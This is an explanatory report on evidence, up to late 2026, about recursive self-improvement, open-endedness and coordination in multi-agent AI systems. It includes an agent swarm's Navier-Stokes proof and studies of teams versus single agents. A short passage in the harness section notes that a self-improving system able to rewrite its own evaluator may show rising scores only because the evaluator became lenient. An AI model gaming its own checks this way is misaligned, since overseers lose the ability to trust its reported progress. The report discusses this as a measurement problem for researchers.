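# Whether Multi-Agent AI Systems Could Recursively Self-Improve or Become Openly General: The Evidence to December 2026

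## The claims at issue and the tests that separate them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task, or in a shared setting, and affect one another. The agents usually run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and by late 2026 the largest groups numbered in the thousands. People make three strong claims about such groups: that they could improve themselves repeatedly, using each improvement to make further ones; that they could reach general ability with no fixed limit; and that they reason strategically about others. An experiment can strongly support one of these claims without providing evidence for or against the others, so the report first needs to define its terms and tests.

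### Agents, harnesses and groups

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "agent" for a model that runs in a loop, which excludes a model called once for a single answer. The agent takes in the current state of things (a file, an error message, the reply from a tool), chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. A coding agent, for instance, reads a bug report, runs the program, gets an error, edits a line and runs the program again.

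The harness is the code around the model that makes the loop possible. It consists of the standing instructions, the tools, the memory, the stopping rules, and whatever directs several agents at once. A harness is ordinary text and code, so both people and the agent can read and edit it.

Groups of agents differ mainly in who can send messages to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes four arrangements. Independent agents work without contact, and a final step collects their outputs, for example by a vote. In a centralised system, a coordinator exchanges messages with helper agents, which do not message one another. In a decentralised system, every agent can message every other. A hybrid system keeps the coordinator but adds some direct links between helpers. According to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in multi-agent systems, the coordinator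 breaks the request into intermediate goals, hands out subtasks, watches progress, and decides whether to carry on, change strategy or stop.

A swarm here means a large multi-agent system, usually made of copies of one model, that organises its own division of labour. If every agent can message every other, the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten agents to 499,500 with a thousand. Large groups without a coordinator therefore tend to need some common mechanism for coordinating, and *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) mentions shared blackboards, voting and auctions. The same paper reports that central control dominated in practice in 2025, at least among published case studies from one software platform.

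### Coordination and strategic reasoning

Coordination, the most modest of the claims, means that agents divide a task, pass results along, and get further together than they would have apart. Testing it requires a budget-matched comparison, which gives both sides the same resources. A hundred agents use roughly a hundred times the computing power of one, and a single agent might do as well if it had a hundred tries and only the best was kept. It also matters which resource the experimenters match. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that two self-improving systems may make the same number of proposals and still differ in the text they process, the training they do and the hours they take.

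Strategic reasoning means choosing actions by predicting how other agents, with aims of their own, will respond. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) sorts what an intelligent mind has to deal with into random factors, hidden facts, the actions of other agents and its own actions. A mind can plan its own actions but can only predict those of other agents. Copies of one model working on the same theorem can coordinate very well with hardly any such prediction, because they share a goal and none of them gains by misleading another. Evidence of strategic reasoning therefore has to come from settings where aims conflict, and the test is whether an agent's choices change when the other side's incentives do.

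### Generality, open-endedness and the observer

Open-ended generality combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. Generality is competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not built or tuned for. Open-endedness is the capacity to keep producing things that are both new and worth learning from, with no fixed end point. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, gives the most exact definition of open-endedness.

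A system puts out a series of artifacts: aircraft designs, proofs, ways of playing a game. An observer looks at them in order and keeps a statistical model that predicts later artifacts from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every T after it, some still later T′ exists with

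E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that something less predictable always lies further ahead. It is learnable if more history always helps, which means that for any t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer, and its past helps the observer predict what comes next. A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns what static looks like and after that nothing is new. A television that jumps at random between unrelated kinds of static keeps surprising the observer, but it is not open-ended either, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

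Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new but learn nothing from any of them, while a superintelligent alien understands them perfectly and finds nothing new. The system is open-ended only for an engineering student, who finds the designs new and learns from them. Awkwardly, this means a system stops being open-ended for humans once they can no longer understand its output, even if it is still making discoveries.

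Two examples from Hughes and colleagues show that a system can have either property without the other. They classed AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that defeated even people who had studied its earlier ones, but it played only Go. The large language models of 2024 were general, but Hughes and colleagues judged them not open-ended, because a model trained on a fixed body of data cannot go on surprising an observer who has learned that data. They allowed that a model might recombine ideas without end if something outside it could check which combinations are valid. An agent with a proof checker or a test suite has such a check, so the 2024 judgment does not settle whether agents can be open-ended.

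Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span considered. AdA, an agent that learned games in a simulated 3D world with some 25 billion task variants, produced new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month. Any experiment has such a horizon, so no finite run can establish that a system has "no fixed limit", though a plateau can be strong evidence against it.

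### Where the idea of recursive self-improvement comes from

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is improvement in which the gains also make the system better at producing further gains. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Yudkowsky gave the name "seed AI" to an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and drew a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement that is still central to this debate. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. Human culture is the standard example, because knowledge made it easier to gain more knowledge while human brains stayed much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also increase the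 improver's own intelligence. Yudkowsky declined to infer from human history that strong self-improvement would follow an exponential curve, whether as a lower bound early on or as an upper bound later.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone. Requiring proof gives a strong guarantee that each rewrite is an improvement, but the machine must skip every improvement whose value it cannot prove, which may be most of them when time and memory are limited.

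Present-day systems generally use a score where Schmidhuber used a proof. The evaluator is whatever supplies the score, which can be a test suite, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a person. The improver is the part of the system that proposes and makes the changes. In a typical loop, the improver suggests a change, the evaluator scores the result, and the system keeps the change if the score went up.

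### Five claims about self-improvement

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five senses in which a loop like this can succeed. For each sense, the table lists the evidence needed and the insufficient evidence that people may offer instead.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one on an equal budget | A gain on tasks that played no part in development, with a grader independent of the loop's own evaluator | A higher score from the loop's own evaluator; a count of accepted changes |
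| Accumulation | Performance rises from round to round | An outside check of each retained version on the same fixed tasks | One check at the end |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when run again from the start | Two or more full reruns, each with an outside check, and the spread between them | Repeated testing of one finished system |
| Better improver | A later improver makes better successors than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final product; the mere ability to edit the improver |
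| Compounding | The gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests with widening margins over a stated period, and the total cost | A few good rounds; accelerating scores inside the loop |

The first row requires untouched tasks because a loop's scores can rise without any real improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show this with a loop in which every proposal is worthless. Scores on a finite set of tasks are noisy, so some worthless changes score above the current version by luck, and the loop keeps them. With 99 proposals and independent noise, the loop accepts 4.2 of them on average. If the noise is normally distributed, the reported gain is about 2.5 times its standard deviation. A standard deviation of 2 points would therefore produce a reported gain of about 5 points, even though the expected gain on fresh tasks is zero.

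The five claims run from least to most demanding, but a system can meet a later one without meeting those before it. A loop might produce a good final system every time it runs, even if performance dips partway through each run. A later improver might be better than an earlier one even though the run that produced it did not yield a better product. A loop with a fixed improver can fully satisfy the claims of a better product, accumulation and repeatability. Many useful systems work this way, and they are examples of what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement. They do not count as recursive self-improvement unless the improver itself gets better.

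### A swap test, worked through

In a swap test, experimenters give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the successors the two improvers produce.

In an invented example, a coding agent solves 40% of a set of test tasks. A second agent, the improver, has instructions for editing harnesses. It works on the coding agent for fifty rounds and can also rewrite its own instructions. Afterward, the coding agent solves 60% of the tasks. Someone could easily report this as a system that has learned to improve itself.

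Suppose the improver from before the first round and the improver from after the fiftieth are each given a fresh copy of the original 40% agent. Each has ten rounds to improve its copy, using the same model and the same computing budget. On tasks new to both agents, the one produced by the old improver solves 46% and the one produced by the new improver solves 47%.

The product gained 20 points, while the improver gained 1. The 20 points came mostly from fifty rounds of ordinary work, with each round building on the useful edits of earlier ones while the improver stayed about as good as it had been. If the old improver had never changed, and had added 6 points in its first ten rounds and then 5, 4, 3 and 2 over the next four sets of ten as the easy faults ran out, the agent would still have reached 60%. The improver's 1-point gain may be due to chance, which typically moves a score near 47%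 by about 2 points in either direction on a test of 500 tasks.

More data from the original run would not have shown whether the new improver was better, because the old improver worked only on the weak agent and the new one only on the strong agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that when the agent's state fully determines the improver, the data from any number of such runs are equally consistent with the improver making no difference. In their example, two starting states both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 from one and 0.8 from the other. If an early improver is observed on the hard state and a late improver on the easy state, the late one looks better by 0.7, although the difference comes entirely from the states. The opposite error is also possible, because gains may shrink as an agent nears its ceiling even while the improver is getting better.

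Two papers on robots and other physical systems offer advice on setting up a fair test. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a successor can score higher because of accumulated experience. The test must therefore restore the old improver's earlier weights, memory snapshot, or code and prompts, depending on where it holds its knowledge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends several different starting systems, since an improver may be better from one start and worse from another. It also asks that the new improver make agents better in absolute terms, as well as outperform the old one. If the old improver makes an agent 3 points worse and the new one makes it 1 point worse, the new one does better but still harms the agent. For multi-agent systems, a fair test should also give both improvers the same total budget, even if the later one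 has fifty agents and the earlier one has five.

Researchers often run a different experiment, in which they let one loop change its improver, keep the improver fixed in another, and compare the two at the end. This tests whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run. But the two loops produce different agents along the way, so the result alone does not show that the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same starting point.

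Only a small minority of the studies that claim a better improver report a swap test with matched budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a swap test of a system called MetaRSI in which the original and updated improvers each worked on a copy of the same released system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. The 2.3-point difference is decent evidence that the updated improver is better from that starting point and on those tasks, but it is not evidence of compounding, which would require growing margins over further generations. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a test with three runs for each of two improvers and calls the outcome inconclusive.

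### Harness, weights, or the next model

Systems that "improve themselves" differ greatly in what they change, and what they change affects how far the improvement can go and how well anyone can test it.

An agent can rewrite its harness while the model stays frozen. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a task agent and the agent that edits it into a single program, so the editing part can also rewrite itself. Harness changes take effect immediately, and anyone can read them. Swap tests take fairly few resources. The frozen model probably limits the gains, because better instructions and tools can draw only so much out of it. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

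A system can also change its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by generating practice problems, solutions or scores and training the model on them. The gain persists in the model itself, but a model can also get worse by training on its own mistakes. Chen, Wang and Qu note that the quality of the self-generated training signal limits the gain.

AI agents can also help people build the next model, by writing code, running experiments and suggesting methods. This route can affect everything that goes into a model, and the largest claims rest on it. It is also the hardest to test, because even if the next model is much better, new chips, new data and human researchers will have contributed too. A proper swap test would mean building two successors from the same start, one with the older AI assistants and one with the newer. This would be enormously expensive at the scale of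 a leading company, so evidence from the companies is likely to be indirect, such as the share of code that AI writes.

In any of these cases the system may also be able to alter its own evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu's main distinction is between bounded refinement, which is measured against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended RSI, in which the system also rewrites the standard. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded. Once a system can change its own evaluator, a rising score may mean only that the evaluator has become more lenient, so someone has to keep a fixed test outside the loop to check whether the system has improved.

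## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. The agents produced a proof in under four days, and a proof checker confirmed it. This is the largest demonstration of coordination among AI agents so far, but it is harder to tell how much the result depended on having 10,000 of them.

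### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. They treat the fluid as continuous, ignoring its molecules, and include viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The alternative is a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed at some point grows without bound within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would be a failure of the equations. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out that it would matter little to weather forecasters, because they already know from experience where their simulations work.

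In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A solver may prove any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth, in unbounded space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). OpenAI's agents proved statements C and D, which are that a smooth flow can break down in those same two settings when a smooth outside force is allowed.

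Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, give the theorem exactly. For every viscosity ν > 0 there is a smooth force f, confined to a bounded region and a limited period, and a flow with velocity u and pressure π that starts at rest and satisfies

∂ₜu + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇π = f, div u = 0

from time 0 up to time 1. The kinetic energy stays bounded throughout, while the maximum speed grows without bound as t approaches 1.

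OpenAI's construction defines the force by substituting a chosen flow into the left side of the equation. Anyone can define a force this way, but if the flow blows up, the force normally does too. The difficulty was finding a flow for which the separate terms on the left become infinite but cancel so precisely that their sum stays smooth.

The flow that achieves this is a vortex that spirals inward while it shrinks and becomes more elongated. Its width shrinks like (1−t)^(1/2) and its length like (1−t)^(1/2−h), where h is a positive number below 1/100, and its speed grows at most like (1−t)^(−1/2−h). Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy in the core is at most of the order of

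(1−t) · (1−t)^(1/2−h) · (1−t)^(−1−2h) = (1−t)^(1/2−3h),

which goes to zero. The fluid can reach unlimited speed on a finite supply of energy because less and less of it moves that fast.

The proof leaves the unforced statements, A and B, undecided. The force can't simply be removed from this construction, because Constantin and colleagues prove that in a vortex of this kind the force cannot vanish near the singular point.

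### How the run went

The account in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) begins on 28 August, when the company started training a new internal model. The model was considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was then selling to the public. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They assigned agents running on the new model to every open Millennium problem and a few other important problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

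OpenAI also gave the agents problems that it considered easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) explains that Chen and Hou's earlier proof that smooth Euler flows can blow up needed a solid wall around the fluid. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that blowup can occur without a wall or an outside force.

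This surprised the researchers, who moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler proof in those agents' prompts. When a version of the model with more training became available, they switched the agents to it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others in new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received this kind of guidance.

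The agents finished their proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it. The 88 hours probably include the 50 spent on Euler, since OpenAI counts from the launch of the first agents. If so, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes that followed the Euler proof lasted at most about 38 hours.

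The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents spent most of their effort on their own reasoning and rarely contacted one another. Across all the problems, agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI similarly estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

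People therefore made the large decisions. They chose the problems, noticed which one the agents were making progress on, moved the agents to it and carried ideas between groups that could not talk to each other. OpenAI says these ideas were the agents' own intermediate results. Within a group, the agents could organise themselves. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has described agents that divide up work, review it and form layers of coordination on their own, according to Xu Chao's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese report on an interview with him.

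### Where the approach came from

The general strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build a flow from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they produce a singularity. By 2023 they had produced a singularity for a version of the Euler equations, but combining the layers made the force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth force.

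Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a private capacity, had spent most of a year extending this strategy with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. A rumour about their work started OpenAI's run, and they announced a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

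This makes the run poor evidence that a swarm can find a new approach by itself. The agents could read the published literature, and statements C and D already mention a smooth force, so nobody had to think of adding one. The agents did complete the step from a rough force to a smooth one in the Navier–Stokes equations, which was still very hard.

### What the swarm contributed

Brown credited the success to a very powerful model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not compared the two because running thousands of agents is so expensive. The Euler result supports Brown's view, since fewer than 100 agents running on the same new model settled a famous problem in about two days.

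However, a single agent could have finished in days only if almost everything the other agents wrote was unnecessary. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 32 million tokens in 88 hours, roughly one four-thousandth of the 130 billion used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Writing all 130 billion would take it about 41 years.

Much of what the agents wrote was probably unnecessary. The finished manuscript has 166 pages, or very roughly 200,000 tokens, so the agents wrote more than half a million tokens for each token in it. Some of that was repetition, and some was work on approaches that failed. But nobody knew beforehand which approaches would fail, and a lone agent would have had to try many of them one after another.

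Understanding AI also reports an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, that gives a rough idea of the delay. It treats speed as growing with the number of agents raised to the power λ, the parallelisability of the work, which Ord puts between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms running on an earlier OpenAI model. Ten thousand agents would then work 100 to 630 times as fast as one, so one agent would need between one and six years to do what took the swarm 88 hours. A thousand agents would need 12 to 18 days. This extrapolates a long way from a different model, so the figures could easily be off by a large factor, but they make Brown's remark about 1,000 agents plausible if a wait of a couple of weeks is acceptable.

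This is consistent with Brown's explanation of why OpenAI builds swarms. He told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so it makes sense to have many agents think at the same time. He added that this is less efficient because no single agent has all the context. Even so, the run did in 88 hours what Patel estimated would take one person 4,000 years of full-time thinking. So the problem may have been solvable mainly because of the model, with the swarm mainly reducing the time needed to days. Naam (2026) similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that swarms in general help more with speed than with intelligence.

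One of Brown's forecasts suggests that the swarm might deserve a little more credit. According to Xu, Brown had measured mathematical tasks by how long they take a person and found that the length models could handle grew about tenfold a year, from school problems that take seconds to olympiad problems that take 100 minutes. On that trend, he expected the first Millennium problem to be solved around 2028, but it was solved in 2026. The new model may have been ahead of the trend, or the 10,000 agents may have done in September what a single agent on a later model would have done.

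Only a comparison with at least two parts could separate these explanations. In one, smaller groups would get the same model, prompts and total number of tokens. In the other, 10,000 agents would work without exchanging messages, and a checker would pick out any valid proof. The second part would test coordination more directly, because the published run does not show that thousands of isolated attempts would have failed. Nobody can settle the question from the run itself, because the number of agents, the model, the prompts and the available results all changed within four days. Brown acknowledged to Patel that the science of multi-agent systems at this scale is not very good. In controlled tests on other tasks, Anthropic found that most of the benefit came with the first ten agents.

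### Why a proof checker suits a swarm

A large group produces a great many wrong answers, and someone has to find the right one among them. Suppose that 10,000 agents work separately, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a valid proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%.

On average, two of the 10,000 attempts will be valid proofs, and many of the others may look convincing. A vote would not find the valid ones, and no team of mathematicians could read every attempt. A program that can check each attempt finds them with little compute, and the only downside of an extra attempt is then the compute it uses.

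The same applies to errors inside one long proof. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. A group that divides a long proof among thousands of agents would therefore have little reason to trust the result unless it could check each part. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, regardless of who wrote it or how badly. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him as the most horrendous he had ever read, but the two had a version of their Euler result verified in Lean by 22 August, before they had a readable write-up.

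OpenAI describes the Lean work as coming after the agents had found their proof, and does not mention agents using Lean during the search. Lean may therefore have served only to confirm the finished proof. Other features of mathematics help a group during the search. Once one agent has proved a result correctly, every other agent can rely on it, so the Euler proof could go into thousands of prompts at once. Agents can also do nearly all of the work by thinking, without waiting for experiments. Brown contrasts this with AI research, where people have to train a model and look at the outcome before they know what to try next, and extra agents cannot remove that wait.

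People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. If someone had left out the condition that the force be smooth, Lean would have accepted a proof of a much weaker theorem. But checking one statement is far easier than checking 166 pages of argument, and few tasks outside mathematics and programming can be checked so thoroughly with so little human effort.

### Self-improvement and generality

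The agents built on their own results. The Euler proof helped with Navier–Stokes, and ideas from one group helped another. This is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, in which knowledge accumulates while the improver stays the same. Proving a theorem about a vortex does not make an agent better at designing agents. The agents also became more capable when OpenAI gave them the newer version of its model during the run, but OpenAI trained that version and does not report that the agents helped. The run would count as a step in recursive self-improvement if OpenAI trained a later model on the agents' work and that model outperformed its predecessor as an improver in a swap test, but OpenAI has reported no such test.

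The evidence for generality is also thin. OpenAI started its agents on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one, which people had picked out as the most promising after the Euler result. Both results are in the same branch of mathematics. Brown describes the model behind them as general, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company built it for fluid equations. But that claim is about the model rather than the swarm, and testing it would require many unrelated kinds of task. The swarm would add generality of its own only if it succeeded at kinds of task that one agent on the same model could not do with the same budget.

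## One agent against many on the same task

The Navier–Stokes run did not show how much the number of agents mattered. Smaller experiments are better suited to testing this, because researchers can keep the model and task fixed and change only the number of agents or how they communicate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, compares one agent with larger groups on the same task. According to Understanding AI, the biggest gain came from going from one agent to ten, and larger groups added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Ten agents would need 20 hours to use as much compute as 100 agents use in two, so the two-hour result shows what a large group can do before a deadline, but not whether it uses compute efficiently.

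*Avalon-M1* (2026) applies a similar design to DRACO, a benchmark in which agents research a question and write a report. A single agent competed with an organisation in which a "CEO" agent could hire up to eight specialists. Each side had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes for research, after which the CEO could take as long as it needed to write the report. The organisation did worse only at 3 minutes, probably because planning and hiring took time that the single agent spent on research. Here too, the organisation had more compute for the same research time, since eight specialists can search eight times as much per minute.

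In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers scored higher than a single agent on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, but cost more and took longer.

### What a group gains and loses by dividing the work

A language model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and long stretches of similar material can cause it to make mistakes. Each agent has its own window, so an agent reading company filings doesn't also have to keep everything another has found in the news in its window. Agents can also try different approaches at the same time and check one another's work.

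These advantages are easy to confuse with the effect of using more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which several agents search in parallel. Claude Research beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many such gains to the extra tokens, but notes that a single agent may be unable to use that many effectively in one context window.

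*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. Every arrangement had the same maximum total number of steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are all out of date, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact numbers.

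The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. On a test of financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Financial research is easy to divide because one agent can look through regulatory filings while another searches the news. On PlanCraft, which asks agents to make objects in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8% and the four kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients into place and crafted the object. Teams with a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so dividing the work only added messages, which used up steps the team needed for the task.

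This overhead, relative to a single agent, ranged from 58% for agents working independently to 515% for the hybrid arrangement. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent solved more than about 45% of a benchmark. I don't expect that threshold to carry over to new models, but teams may well have less to add when one agent is already good at a task. The evidence on this is mixed, since the ProgramBench study found the largest gains on its easy tasks.

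A group of agents can also fail to use information that is split among its members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Most groups based their choice on the facts that every agent already knew.

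Extra compute does not always make up for these drawbacks. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a single agent and a team with fixed roles each solved 73.9% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, even though the team had two to three times the compute.

### Teams that share checked results

The best evidence for teams comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released on 17 September. The researchers had two to five copies of a model work on the same problem, with no leader or assigned roles. The agents shared a log of findings and a record of scores. The researchers told them to start with different approaches and to adopt another agent's approach only if it had a clearly better result. They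 then compared the teams' results with the best result from copies that worked alone.

| Task | Model | Budget per agent | Best of the separate agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3: 25 puzzle games with unknown rules | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The benchmark's limit on actions per level | 2.2% solved, with five agents | 8.0% solved, with five agents |
| Packing irregular pieces into the smallest rectangle | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 hours | Score of 0.883 | 0.945, with three agents |
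| The same packing task | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.893 | 0.922, with four agents |
| Compressing a program that reads handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 hours | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes, with four agents |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: 89 command-line tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equal for every agent | 62.4% solved, with two agents | 60.7% solved, with two agents |

The team also beat the best earlier packing score, 0.894, and the smallest digit reader by a person, 2,461 bytes.

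The budgets matched more closely on some tasks than on others. In the three-hour packing test, 60 solo runs and 20 runs by teams of three each came to 180 agent-hours. In the 72-hour version, the solo agents had the larger budget, with twelve runs against two runs by teams of four. In the puzzle games, each agent had the same number of actions, but the teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. So Park and colleagues also counted how many separate agents it would take to match a team of five. The answer was 33, which together used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

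Agents working alone failed all 64 attempts at LP85, one of the games, while teams of five finished it in 13 of 20 trials. A solo agent given five times the normal action budget still scored at most 10% on the game's levels.

A lone agent might occasionally finish the game, since 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%. But even at that rate, at least one of five agents working separately would succeed only 21% of the time, so communication must have made a large difference on LP85.

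The overall figure of 8.0% is less reliable, because the teams of five finished only four of the 25 games, and more than four-fifths of their successes came from LP85 and one other game. Communication increased the average furthest level reached on 18 games, including some that no team finished, and reduced it on the other 7.

The packing runs illustrate how the teams got ahead. In the best one, an agent noticed that its method left gaps and proposed placing each piece where it touched as many others as possible. Its own version was too slow to be much use. A second agent read the description in the log, wrote a faster version and extended it to try every orientation of each piece. A third then added contact with the walls of the box to the count. The strongest solo agent also tried the contact rule but didn't reach the same quality in three hours.

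Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task requires a series of improvements, one after another, and X(i, j) is the time agent i needs to find improvement j. Separate agents finish when the fastest of them has found every improvement by itself. A team moves on as soon as any member finds the next one:

T(separate) = min over i of Σⱼ X(i, j)

T(team) = Σⱼ min over i of X(i, j)

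In this model, a team never takes longer than the fastest of the same number of separate agents. Suppose there are ten improvements and an agent takes a day on average to find each, with exponentially distributed waiting times. The fastest of five separate agents then takes between six and seven days on average, while a team of five takes two.

Real agents get less than this, because the model assumes that sharing takes no effort and that agents keep searching in different directions. Five agents that all follow the same idea are no faster than one. Coordination takes effort at the start, and the team working on the digit reader was behind for about the first hour. When five agents had to split one agent's action budget on LP85, they did worse than a single agent with the whole budget.

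The model also assumes that agents can recognise an improvement. They can get a score at any time in the packing and compression tasks, and can easily tell when one of them has cleared a level in a puzzle game. On Terminal-Bench the official test runs only at the end, which may be why communication did not help there. But the difference of 1.7 percentage points is only one or two tasks, so the result is best read as a tie between teams and separate agents.

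### How large a team should be

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used up to 100 agents, compared with Park and colleagues' maximum of five, and asked how best to organise them. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and attacking a web browser. Every agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt.

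On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone, and the teams' scores were 27% higher on average across all 12. Wang and colleagues also ran a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. The single team did worse as it grew from 64 to 100 agents, and on two of the tasks it scored below the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

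A little statistics explains why an intermediate size can win. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ·a(N),

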